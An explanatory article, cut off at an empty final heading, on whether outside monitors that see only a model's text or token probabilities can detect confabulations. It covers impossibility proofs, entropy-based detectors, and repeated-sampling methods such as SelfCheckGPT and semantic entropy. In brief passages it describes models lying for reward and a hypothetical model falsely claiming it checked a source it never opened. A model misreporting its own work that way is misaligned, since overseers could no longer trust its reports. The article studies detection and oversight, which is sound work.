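# Can outside monitors catch model confabulation without access to internals?

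## What confabulation is and what an outside monitor can see

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The text is usually fluent whether or not it is true. A confabulation is a false or unfounded statement that a model presents as fact, such as a wrong date in a biography or a made-up court case. Most research papers call it a hallucination.

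Wrong sentences of this kind read just like right ones, and most people who rely on a model can see only what it writes. An outside monitor is a person or program with the same limited view. It can question the model, read the answers and ask again, but it cannot read the model's internals, which are the numbers the model computes along the way. How many confabulations a monitor can catch depends first on what counts as a confabulation and on exactly what the monitor sees.

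### Confabulation, lying and unfaithful summaries

The word "confabulation" comes from medicine. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) recounts that clinicians use it for patients, often with brain damage, who fill gaps in memory with false stories without intending to deceive. The lack of intent separates confabulation from lying. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) also excludes cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, on the grounds that they have a different mechanism. A confabulation and a lie can look identical in text, because a single false sentence contains no sign of its cause.

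Failing to follow a supplied document is a different fault. If a user pastes in a contract with a 30-day payment term and the model's summary gives 60 days, anyone with both texts can find the mistake by comparing them. Early work on text generation used "hallucination" mainly for this kind of error. Surveys such as *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) now list factual errors separately from "faithfulness" errors, in which the output departs from what the user asked for. A summary can also be faithful to a document that is wrong.

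Some researchers define "confabulation" more narrowly. Farquhar and colleagues apply it only to claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used to sample tokens. In their example, a model asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?" sometimes answered G12C and sometimes G12D under identical instructions. Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on KRAS G12C, a mutant protein. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term the same way.

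In October 2026 Kim and colleagues gave "confabulation" nearly the opposite meaning. They call an error a "semantic illusion" if some rewording, change of instruction or change of sampling settings produces the right answer. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. The Sotorasib error is therefore a confabulation in the 2024 paper and a semantic illusion in the 2026 one, although Yarin Gal is an author of both. The two definitions of confabulation still overlap, since a model that gives five different wrong answers satisfies both. Here "confabulation" covers both arbitrary and persistent errors.

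The definition covers only what a model presents as fact, so a model that answers "I don't know" has not confabulated. Published tests often fail to separate confident errors from expressed doubt. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 first authors of papers on hallucination, and 23 said that researchers should make this distinction, but only 4 said that their own work had done so. Failing to make it affects results. Across seven detectors that estimate uncertainty, the average suspicion score was 0.61 for questions on which the model admitted doubt under at least one phrasing, compared with 0.54 and 0.43 for the two kinds of confident error. A detector can therefore score well on questions where the model would have expressed doubt itself if asked slightly differently.

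### Three levels of access

Suppose a model has just answered the Sotorasib question with "KRAS G12D". A monitor's options depend on its level of access. The percentages in the middle row are illustrative.

| Access | What the monitor has |
|---|---|
| Text only (black-box) | The words "KRAS G12D", and the words of any further answers the monitor asks for |
| Token probabilities (gray-box) | The text, plus the model's probability for each token: for the last letter, say, 52% for "D" and 46% for "C" |
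| Internals (white-box) | All of the above, plus hidden states (long lists of numbers computed for every token at every layer of the model) and attention patterns (how strongly each token draws on each earlier one) |

With text alone, the monitor can ask the question ten times and see whether the last letter changes, look the drug up, or ask another model to judge the answer. With token probabilities, it can see the near-tie between "D" and "C" from a single answer. Services report these probabilities as natural logarithms, so a value near 0 means near-certainty. In an example for Google's Gemini models from *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), the chosen word had a log probability of -0.0214, or about 98%. However, token probabilities mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" without being uncertain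 about the capital of France. With access to internals, a monitor can also use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's hidden states whether a statement is false.

Papers define the access levels differently. The *OpenHalDet* benchmark (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts detectors much as the table does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts a model's written reasoning and even some activation patterns in the gray-box level. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes its detector as needing only "black-box access to token logits", the raw scores behind the token probabilities. Readers who see "black-box" in an abstract should therefore check what access the method needs, because it may be more than a customer can get.

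Customers of closed commercial models usually get text only. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells customers to remove requests for token probabilities whenever the model's reasoning is on. Reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, though it can in GPT-6.1 Terra and some others. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface run on Claude models ignores such requests and always leaves the token-probability field empty. Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 and has since withdrawn them from newer models. A developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug, in a thread titled *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return the probabilities and that this is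 intended.

Older models can give outside users more information. In the experiments in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini returned probabilities for the first token of an answer, while the other closed services either rejected the request or returned nothing usable. Professional evaluators may get no more access than customers. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside assessors often have only black-box access, and the developer decides whether they get more.

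Even text-only access has become slightly more limited. Researchers studying how answers vary would like to control temperature, the setting for how random the choice of each token is. But OpenAI tells developers to omit the setting when reasoning is on, and Anthropic lists recent Claude models that reject any value below 1. A customer can still ask the same question ten times, but only at the provider's setting.

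### The kinds of error to look for

Confabulations differ in how they behave when the monitor asks again, and in whether anything outside the model could settle them.

A *varying error* changes from one sample to the next. When Farquhar and colleagues asked the model LLaMA 2 Chat 70B what the protein STARD10 does, it said the protein regulated the mTOR pathway, then the cell's internal skeleton, then a step in the division of reproductive cells. The reference answer was that STARD10 transfers lipids. Even a reader who knows no biology can see from the disagreement between the answers that something is wrong.

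A *repeated error* is a wrong answer that a model gives in the same or nearly the same form every time. For instance, the model may have learned a popular misconception from its training text. The consistency makes the error look like knowledge. Sebastian Farquhar acknowledged this limit of his own method in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

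Such errors can be very stable. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether resellers of model access were secretly substituting a different model. They used questions near the edge of a model's knowledge, where its pattern of recall, including repeatable wrong answers, can identify it. Across 16 commercial services, the test detected all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense and rejected none of the 16 genuine models.

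*Invented sources* are a familiar problem in the courts. OATML's blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), from the Oxford group behind the *Nature* paper of the same name, gives the example of a lawyer who asks ChatGPT for legal precedents and receives made-up cases. The natural response is a provenance check, which tests whether the case exists and holds what the model attributes to it. This is easy for a published judgment but may take several phone calls for an interview or a private letter.

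Other claims concern things for which *no public record exists*. A model asked what two railway clerks said to each other over lunch in 1934 may produce a conversation that no search will confirm or refute. The monitor can flag the claim as unsupported, which is a weaker finding than flagging it as false.

Some confabulations are true statements reached by guessing. If a model alternates between G12C and G12D, the samples that say G12C are correct but hardly count as knowledge. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a related case, "procedural hallucination", in which every statement in the answer is true but the model reached it by flawed reasoning or without support in its training data. A monitor who looks up the answer will correctly pass it, but it would be a mistake to treat a lucky answer as evidence that the model is reliable on the next question. Experiments that grade answers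 against a reference also count lucky guesses as correct, so their scores provide little information about this class of confabulation.

A *false processing claim* is a false statement by a model about how it reached its answer or what it did along the way. Suppose a model gives a company's revenue and adds "I checked this against the annual report", but it never opened the report. A monitor could catch this from a log of the model's searches. But if the model says it added two numbers by rounding them first, the monitor has no log to check, because the claim is about the model's internal computation.

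These classes overlap. When asked the same question repeatedly, a model may produce the same invented court case or a new one each time, and these two patterns require different checks.

### What detection scores mean

Most detectors give each answer a suspicion score, and most papers evaluate the detector by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half. Suppose two false answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The false answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one false and one true answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

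To use the scores, an operator picks a threshold and flags every answer that scores above it. Recall is the share of false answers that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true answers it flags. Lowering the threshold generally raises both rates, though one may stay the same.

None of these numbers depends on how common false answers are, but the value of a flag depends on it heavily. Take 1,000 answers of which 50 are false, and a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. It flags 40 of the 50 false answers. It also flags 95 of the 950 true ones. Of its 135 flags, 40 are right, or about 30%. In general, if $p$ is the share of false answers, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

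$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

With the same detector, about 77% of flags are right when 300 in 1,000 answers are false, but only about 7% are right when 10 in 1,000 are false. A detector will therefore look far more trustworthy when tested on hard trivia questions, which the model often gets wrong, than in an office where the model is usually right. This happens even though the detector in this example is reasonably good. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate would normally go with an AUROC of at least 0.85, while the method of Farquhar and colleagues averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task.

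Whether 30% precision is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged answer. If a person checks each one, 95 unnecessary searches may be worthwhile to find 40 errors. If the system blocks them, the user loses 95 correct answers. Of the 865 unflagged answers, 10 are false, or about 1.2%, compared with 5% of all answers.

### The comparison with human fact-checkers

An outside monitor is in much the same position as a magazine fact-checker, who did not watch the reporter write the article and cannot look inside the reporter's head. The fact-checker can still call the people quoted or ask for the document behind a figure. The record of human fact-checkers therefore offers some evidence of how much a monitor can find out without seeing how a text was produced.

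Su, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare two kinds of tool in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*. They describe fact verification as checking a claim against outside evidence, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote the claim. Hallucination detection, as they define it, also draws on the process that generated the text. They ran both on the same model answers and found that each caught errors the other missed, and that combinations did better than either alone. Their distinction does not match the one between outside and inside monitoring. They count agreement across repeated samples as a signal from the model's own process, but a monitor with text-only access can collect that signal by asking the model again.

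That is also the first weakness in the comparison with people. A monitor can have a model write the same article ten times with no memory of the earlier drafts and then look for the details that change, which no editor can do with a reporter.

In other respects the monitor is worse off than a fact-checker. A reporter who has done the work has notes, recordings and telephone numbers that a checker can ask for. A model that answers from its training has no such records. If the monitor asks where a figure came from, the model generates more text, which may itself be a confabulation. A reporter also risks their reputation and job, which gives them some reason to be careful before the checker sees the article. A checker may spend days on one article, whereas a monitor may have to review thousands of answers an hour. Most of those answers are true, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many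 false alarms.

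## Proofs about monitors that see only text

Any monitor that sees only text will miss some errors. Two papers make the stronger claim that, under certain assumptions, no such monitor can be reliable, whatever method it uses. Karbasi, Montasser, Sous and Velegkas (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove this for a monitor that learns only from true statements. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue it for a monitor that reads a model's answers and can do only limited checking. The practical significance of these results depends on how well their assumptions fit a real monitor.

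### Learning from true statements alone

Karbasi and colleagues treat detection as a game. K is the unknown set of true statements among infinitely many possible ones, and the monitor has a possibly infinite list of candidates for K. The model is represented by the set G of statements it can output, and it hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. An adversary shows the monitor true statements one at a time, in any order, but must eventually show every one. After each statement, the monitor may check whether the model can output particular statements, and then it gives a verdict on whether the model hallucinates. The monitor wins if its verdicts are all correct from some point on, even if it never detects that it has reached that point. Learning theorists call this success "in the limit".

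In the paper's example, the statements are whole numbers, and each candidate for K consists of the multiples of some number. Suppose the true statements are the even numbers. A model that outputs the multiples of 4 makes no errors, although it leaves out 2 and 6. A model that outputs the multiples of 3 is right about 6 but wrong about 3 and 9. If all the numbers are positive, the monitor can win this game by guessing that K is the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. Once the adversary shows 2, that guess is correct and stays correct. The monitor then flags the second model because it outputs 3.

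For other lists of candidate true sets, no monitor succeeds. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025) give a simple example in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, where either all integers are true or all but one are. They use it to show that no learner can always identify the true set. The same argument works against a monitor when the model can output every integer, because such a model hallucinates only if some integer is false.

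1. The adversary shows the integers in order but holds back 5. If this went on forever, 5 would be false, so the monitor must at some point declare that the model hallucinates.
2. The adversary then shows 5 and starts holding back some other integer that it has not yet shown. Everything so far fits the possibility that this new integer is false, so the monitor must sooner or later raise the alarm again.
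3. The adversary repeats this forever and ends up showing every integer. All integers are therefore true and the model never hallucinated, but the monitor has raised infinitely many false alarms.

Charikar and colleagues point out that a learner allowed to name two candidates can always include the right one here. This doesn't help the monitor, because "all integers" and "all but one" lead to opposite verdicts on this model.

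Karbasi and colleagues prove in general that detecting hallucination is possible exactly when identifying K from true examples is possible. It is fairly easy to show that a method for identifying K makes detection possible. The monitor takes the method's current guess at K and searches the list of statements, going a little further each time, for one that the model outputs and the guess excludes. Once the guess is correct and the search has reached the model's first false statement, the monitor's verdict is also correct.

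The other direction uses a working detector to identify K. After t examples, the method takes the first t candidates for K and drops any that lacks a statement the adversary has shown. It then runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if the candidate were a model. A candidate that contains all of K plus something extra does hallucinate, so the detector eventually rejects it. The method drops a candidate that lacks part of K when the missing statement appears. It guesses the first candidate that passes both tests, and its guess eventually settles on K.

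This matters because identification from true examples usually fails. E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that it fails for most of the standard collections in formal language theory. Dana Angluin later showed that it succeeds exactly when each candidate has a finite "tell-tale" set of examples that rules out every smaller candidate inside it. For the multiples of 6, the number 6 is enough. For the set of all integers, no finite set works, because there is always another integer that might be false.

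Detection becomes possible if someone also labels false statements. The adversary now shows every statement in the stock, marked true or false. The monitor passes the model until the adversary shows a false statement that the model can output, and flags it from then on. A model that never errs is therefore never flagged, and a model that does err is eventually flagged because its false statements eventually appear with labels. This works for every list of candidates that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) reports a similar reversal for models that generate text. For most collections, a model trained only on true examples cannot cover all the true statements without also producing false ones, but a model that also gets labelled false examples can.

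Karbasi and colleagues read their result as support for training with human feedback, which seems a bit generous. The labelled stream in effect labels every statement eventually, so the monitor in the proof can catch the model once one of its errors appears there, without learning anything general about what false statements look like.

### How much the game resembles real monitoring

The verdict in this game is about the whole model, but in practice a monitor usually has to judge one answer. The impossibility doesn't hold for single answers. A monitor can call any fixed statement false until the adversary shows it, and true from then on. The adversary eventually shows every true statement, so this verdict is right in the limit for any list of candidates. It's still a poor monitor, because it calls every truth false until it has read it. Its accuracy is limited by how much it has read, as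 it is for anyone who checks claims by searching.

Success "in the limit" also sets no time limit. Kalavasis and colleagues replaced the adversary with random sampling and studied how fast a learner can identify K. When the collection is identifiable, the chance of a wrong guess can fall exponentially with the number of examples. Otherwise, no learner can make that chance go to zero in every case. The negative result therefore holds even without a hostile ordering, but it requires an infinite list of candidates, because finite lists are always identifiable. A monitor that handles only answers under a thousand words faces a finite number of possible statements, and so a finite (though astronomically long) list of candidates. The impossibility theorem technically doesn't apply to this monitor, which is guaranteed to succeed eventually but may take impractically long.

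The game leaves out prompts and how often a model makes each statement. Prompts are easy to add by treating each question and its answer as one statement. Frequencies are harder to add, and without them a model that would give one false answer to one strange prompt gets the same verdict as a model that is wrong half the time. By that standard every current model hallucinates, so a monitor can win by always giving that verdict, without examining any output.

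The examples in the game are also all true, while a real reference library contains mistakes. Kalavasis and colleagues explicitly exclude errors copied from training data, such as "The Earth is flat", from their definition of hallucination, so the theory leaves out this source of repeated errors.

The theorem also gives no reason to prefer monitors that can read internals. The monitor can already find out whether the model outputs any given statement, but it has no access to K. Because the proof allows G to be any set, nothing inside the model has to carry information about what is true.

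### One question in two possible worlds

Mason and Anand analyze single questions, such as "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In world A the study exists, and the correct response is to report its conclusion. In world B neither the researcher nor the study exists, and the correct response is to decline to answer. Mason and Anand call a model honest in a given world if it gives the correct response there with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. Their first theorem is that, for $\epsilon$ below 0.5, no model whose answer depends only on the question can be honest in both worlds.

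1. The answer depends only on the question, so the probability of each response is the same in A and B.
2. Honesty in A requires the correct conclusion with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.
3. Honesty in B requires declining with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.
4. These are different responses, so their probabilities add up to at least $2(1-\epsilon)$, which is more than 1.

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the model would have to report the conclusion 90% of the time and decline 90% of the time.

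The proof is correct, but it doesn't involve a monitor. It shows that a fixed model can't be right in every possible world, which is equally true of a printed encyclopedia. A real model depends on the world through its training. If Dr. Yamamoto had published a well-known study, the training text would probably have mentioned it, and training would have produced a different model. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that searches before answering, because its answer then depends on what the search returns. Step 1 of the proof fails in that case, although Mason and Anand say the result survives retrieval as long as the user sees only text. They later grant that a model with retrieved documents could behave differently in the two worlds.

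Mason and Anand conclude that providers should export more than text, but the theorem doesn't support this. If the same model receives the same question in both worlds, its token probabilities and hidden states are the same too. *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* states that in standard transformers, the design behind most language models, only one sequence of internal states is compatible with a given token output. Someone who has the model's weights (its learned parameters) and the prompt can therefore recompute its internals by running the text through the model again. Internals help a monitor only if knowing and guessing look different inside the model, which has to be tested by experiment. Mason and Anand assume this difference in their formal model of the richer interface.

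### When checking costs more than the budget

The second theorem covers models that can read retrieved documents. It adds a supervisor who rewards the model's answers but can check an answer only within a budget B. If the model gives a plausible account of the Yamamoto study, and checking it would exceed B in either world, the supervisor can't check that account.

1. The supervisor sees the question, the answer and no check result, in both A and B.
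2. The reward depends only on what the supervisor sees, so it is the same in both worlds.
3. Training changes the model according to the reward, so the expected changes are also the same.
4. Honesty requires giving the account in A, where it may be correct, and declining in B. Training provides no signal for that difference, so the model can't learn it.

Mason and Anand verified their theorems in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In the Lean version of this one, they assume that the supervisor cannot tell the two cases apart and prove that the training updates are then identical. They argue step 4 informally. The theorem is about learning, which is in some tension with their statement that it concerns supervision after deployment and that preparing training data has different costs.

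If a monitor's input is exactly the same whether an answer is true or false, it must flag both cases at the same rate. If that rate is $x$, its false-alarm rate is $x$ and its miss rate is $1-x$. These always add up to 1, so the monitor does no better than a coin toss. This result doesn't depend on how the model was trained.

The same argument appears in other fields. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies it to training in which an automatic checker scores a model's answers and sometimes accepts wrong ones. Swapping every "right" and "wrong" label on the accepted answers leaves the checker's records unchanged, so a monitor that sees only those records is wrong about each accepted answer under one of the two labelings. This holds even if the monitor knows that some accepted answers are wrong. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) proves a version for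 networks of computers, where a late message looks like one that will never come. No monitor there can always give a correct yes or no by the deadline, but one that may also answer "unknown" can always be correct and on time. For the Yamamoto study, the equivalent is a "could not verify" flag.

Mason and Anand also prove that a chain of judges does no better than the first judge if each sees only what the previous one passes on. They exclude judges that go back to the original answer or ask the model more questions. An outside monitor can do both, so the result does not rule out checking the answer again or sampling the model repeatedly.

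The second theorem assumes that the check requires more than B. A search of a bibliographic database might well settle whether Dr. Yamamoto published anything on mitochondria in 2021. If the supervisor has the resources to run that search, the record differs between A and B, and step 1 fails. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to claims that a monitor has the resources to check, and how well lookup systems handle those claims is a separate question. It does apply to claims about private letters and unrecorded conversations, and to many of a model's statements about its own processing, because the monitor has no check within its resources.

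Mason and Anand argue that checking long answers will exceed the budget, because a checker must test how the claims fit together as well as each claim alone. They say the number of connections grows faster than the number of claims when each claim takes part in several. This doesn't follow. If each claim connects to four others, 100 claims have 200 connections and 1,000 claims have 2,000, so the work of checking grows only in proportion to the answer's length.

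A limited budget for checking can also be modeled as random spot checks, instead of a cut-off that excludes any check requiring too many resources. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) does this for AI agents that justify their actions to one another. An audit happens with probability $q$ and covers B types of claim, drawn at random from a fixed set. If $q$ is 0.2 and an audit covers 2 types out of 10, any one type has a 4% chance of being checked, which is poor protection for a single answer. But if a model invents a claim of that type in each of 100 answers, and a check always exposes the invention, the chance of catching at least one is $1 - 0.96^{100}$, or about 98%. The paper's checks are simple tests of format and consistency, so it doesn't show that random audits of hard factual claims would be feasible. Where they are feasible, the supervisor's observations sometimes differ between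 the two worlds, so the second theorem no longer applies.

### Stated confidence and token entropy

Mason and Anand also ran experiments on small open models from four families: OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. In one experiment, they asked the models how confident they were in their answers. Using this stated confidence to pick out correct answers gave an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, so a wrong answer usually came with more confidence than a right one. Confidence was highest for plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. The paper gives no sample size for this test.

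The result seems to conflict with the claim that text carries no reliable signal, because a monitor that rated answers as less reliable the more confident they sounded would score between 0.64 and 0.72. But its designer would need to know in advance whether higher confidence means more errors or fewer, and that isn't stable. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that higher stated confidence went with correct answers on 99 trivia questions, with AUROCs of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. Those figures rest on only nine and eight errors, respectively, and all the questions had answers. Rewording the request for confidence without changing its meaning moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. In the larger OpenHalDet benchmark, Li and colleagues likewise found that the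 usefulness of stated confidence varied strongly between settings.

The main experiment used 200 questions. Half had known answers, including some that sound unlikely, such as that wombat droppings are cube-shaped. The other half had no known answers. They asked about fictional people, papers and events, about the future or private matters, or for citations that don't exist. Each of the four models responded to every question, which gave 800 responses. For the questions without known answers, declining counted as correct. An automatic grader, which relied partly on one of the four models, marked the responses. One author reviewed 80 of them and agreed with the grader on 75.

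The signal under test was token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. If a model gives 98% to one token and 2% to another, the entropy is about 0.10. If it gives 52%, 46% and 2% to three tokens, the entropy is about 0.78. Computing the entropy requires token probabilities but not hidden states, so the experiment compares text-only access with gray-box access.

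Entropy reached an AUROC of 0.757, while no single feature of the text exceeded 0.70. This score measures how well entropy separates questions that have answers from questions that don't, not how well it separates true answers from false ones. Entropy also ranked the questions similarly in all four models, with an average rank correlation of 0.762. Mason and Anand take this to mean that entropy depends more on the question than on the model. If so, a monitor without access to a closed model's probabilities could put the same question to an open model and measure the entropy there. This might work less well for larger and more varied models, since the correlation was only 0.36 in a further test of models accessed through commercial services.

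That further test used the five most likely tokens at each step and gave AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.88 on five additional models. But *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate token at each step, which limits what a monitor can learn about the alternatives.

Mason and Anand then asked how much a monitor gains by using each signal to decide which answers to check. The table shows the percentage of correct outcomes when the monitor checks 10%, 20% or 30% of answers and replaces the fabrications it finds with "cannot answer". The random row is calculated from the unchecked accuracy, assuming that checking a tenth of the answers fixes a tenth of the errors.

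| How the monitor picks answers to check | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.8 | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| At random (calculated) | 78.2 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| By length of answer | 79.2 | 82.8 | 87.6 |
| By token entropy | 81.7 | 86.7 | 90.2 |
| By entropy, plus lookup for citations | 81.1 | 87.7 | 91.8 |

Entropy beats length by 2.5 to 3.9 points, which is useful but doesn't make an impossible task possible. The theorem and the experiment also use "budget" differently. In the theorem, it limits the effort available for each check, which puts some answers out of reach, whereas in the experiment it limits the number of answers checked, and every check succeeds. The table therefore shows how to choose which answers to check when checking works, a case the theorem excludes.

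Mason and Anand report two ways entropy fails as a signal of confabulation. Models trained to decline write "I don't know" with low entropy, just as they write well-known facts, so the signal weakens as models get better at admitting ignorance. Entropy can also be lower for invented citations than for real ones, because a model can fluently produce something that looks like a reference but is less certain of the specific details a real one requires. A monitor that relies on high entropy would therefore flag real citations more readily than invented ones. The paper is also inconsistent about whether fabrications generally have higher or lower entropy. One caption describes plausible fabrications as high in entropy, while another describes fabricated answers as lower in entropy than true ones.

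The proposed remedy for invented citations is to check whether the source exists, for example by searching for its identifier in Crossref, a public registry of academic publications. Any outside monitor can do this without access to token probabilities. In the experiment, adding this lookup raised accuracy from 90.2% to 91.8% when the monitor checked 30% of answers. The gain was small partly because only 25 of the 200 questions asked for invented citations.

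## Experiments that sample the same model repeatedly

A monitor that sees only text can ask a model the same question many times and compare the answers, without needing a reference library. This method is based on the assumption that a model answers consistently when it has learned a fact and inconsistently when it is guessing. It works well for errors that vary between samples, but misses errors that the model repeats. How much this matters depends on how common repeated errors are and whether the monitor can detect them another way.

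### Comparing a passage with fresh drafts

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, introduced an early version of the check for whole passages.

1. The model writes the passage at temperature 0, the least random setting.
2. The monitor sends the same prompt 20 more times at temperature 1 and gets 20 different drafts.
3. For each sentence of the original passage, the monitor checks whether each draft supports it.
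4. A draft that supports the sentence counts 0, one that doesn't counts 1, and an unclear case counts 0.5. The average is the sentence's suspicion score, so a sentence that 15 of the 20 drafts fail to support scores 0.75.

The paper tested five ways of doing step 3. The most accurate was to ask a language model whether the draft supported the sentence, yes or no. A small classifier trained to spot contradictions between two texts was almost as accurate. Another method measured similarity of wording, and a fourth had a program answer multiple-choice questions from each draft. The method that needed the least computation counted words and treated a sentence as suspect if it contained a word that rarely appeared in the drafts.

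For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and human annotators labeled all 1,908 sentences. They judged 40% to be wholly invented, 33% partly wrong and 27% accurate. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flags that are right, averaged over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score 73 in the middle column, because 73% of the sentences are wholly or partly false. The right-hand column gives scores for the harder task of finding wholly invented sentences, leaving out passages in which everything was invented.

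| Method | All false sentences | Invented sentences in mixed passages |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities (best variant) | 87.5 | 38.9 |
| Drafts, compared by word counts | 85.6 | 41.0 |
| Drafts, compared by contradiction classifier | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| Drafts, compared by language model | 93.4 | 53.2 |
| Wikipedia paragraph, compared by language model | 93.6 | 65.3 |

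Text-only access did better here than a single look at the token probabilities. Mason and Anand found the opposite, but they tested text features drawn from one answer at a time. The drafts worked as well as a real reference on the easier task but much worse on the harder one. The harder task is closer to what a monitor faces with a modern model that gets most things right.

The experiment also tested whether an open model's token probabilities can substitute for the answering model's when those are unavailable. Manakul and colleagues used LLaMA-30B to compute the entropy for GPT-3's passages. This entropy correlated with the human ratings of whole passages at about 0.35, compared with 0.52 to 0.58 for GPT-3's own probabilities and 0.78 for the best method using the drafts. Other open models did little better than guessing.

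The average passage had eight sentences, so checking it against 20 drafts takes 160 yes-or-no comparisons, in addition to generating the drafts. Most of this computation turned out to be unnecessary, since using four drafts instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human ratings only from 0.78 to 0.76.

### Counting meanings

Comparing drafts is fairly imprecise because two accurate drafts of a biography may cover different things. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for questions with one short answer, where a monitor can count the different answers it gets, though it must treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer.

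1. The monitor samples ten answers at temperature 1.
2. It sorts them into clusters by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. The monitor compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none fits. In the paper's tests, GPT-3.5 made these comparisons.
3. It computes the entropy of the clusters.

The main version of the method weights each answer by its token probabilities. For monitors that only have text, the paper gives a "discrete" version, where $p_c$ is the share of the samples that fall in cluster $c$:

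$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

If ten samples split 7/2/1 among three answers, then

$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

The entropy here is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten different answers give 2.30 nats, while ten identical answers give 0, the least suspicious score possible, whether the answer is true or false.

Entropy is calculated from how the answers are split, regardless of which are correct, so the 7/2/1 split scores 0.80 whether the seven are right or the one is. Entropy also isn't the probability of an error, and a lower score can come with more errors. An even split between two incompatible answers scores only 0.69, but a model that splits this way is wrong at least half the time, while the 7/2/1 model may be wrong only 30% of the time.

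The average AUROC of 0.79 reported earlier is for the version that uses token probabilities. The text-only version performed about as well. Entropy computed over exact wordings averaged 0.69, so much of the benefit comes from merging paraphrases. Repeated errors also lower the 0.79, because the grading counted every wrong answer as an error.

Sorting answers by meaning can also cause mistakes. LLaMA 2 Chat 70B was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method groups two answers only if each implies the other, and the year alone doesn't imply the full date, so it put them in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

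For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split each passage into individual claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answered each question three more times without seeing its earlier text. This separates uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about what to mention next. They tested the method on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 lesser-known people. It was better at telling false claims from true ones than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

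### How much a better formula could gain

Many methods resemble semantic entropy and differ mainly in how they turn disagreement into a score. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better formula could perform much better on the same samples. They pointed out that all these methods start from the same grid of numbers, which records how strongly each answer implies each of the others. Ten samples, for example, give a ten-by-ten grid. They trained a small neural network to predict from the grid alone whether the model's answer was false, and tested it on separate data. They used its score to estimate the best that any formula could do.

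The experiment used three models (Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B) and two question sets, TriviaQA and SQuAD, the latter containing general-knowledge questions based on Wikipedia. In every setting, the best existing formula performed nearly as well as the trained network. The best formula varied by setting, so an operator would need some labeled examples to choose one.

This ceiling is an estimate, and a network with a different design or more training data might exceed it. It also applies only to methods that use agreement. Ten answers of "baseball" and ten answers of "football" produce identical grids, so nothing computed from the grid can show which is right. A monitor that looks up the answers has information that isn't in the grid.

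### Detection scores for repeated errors

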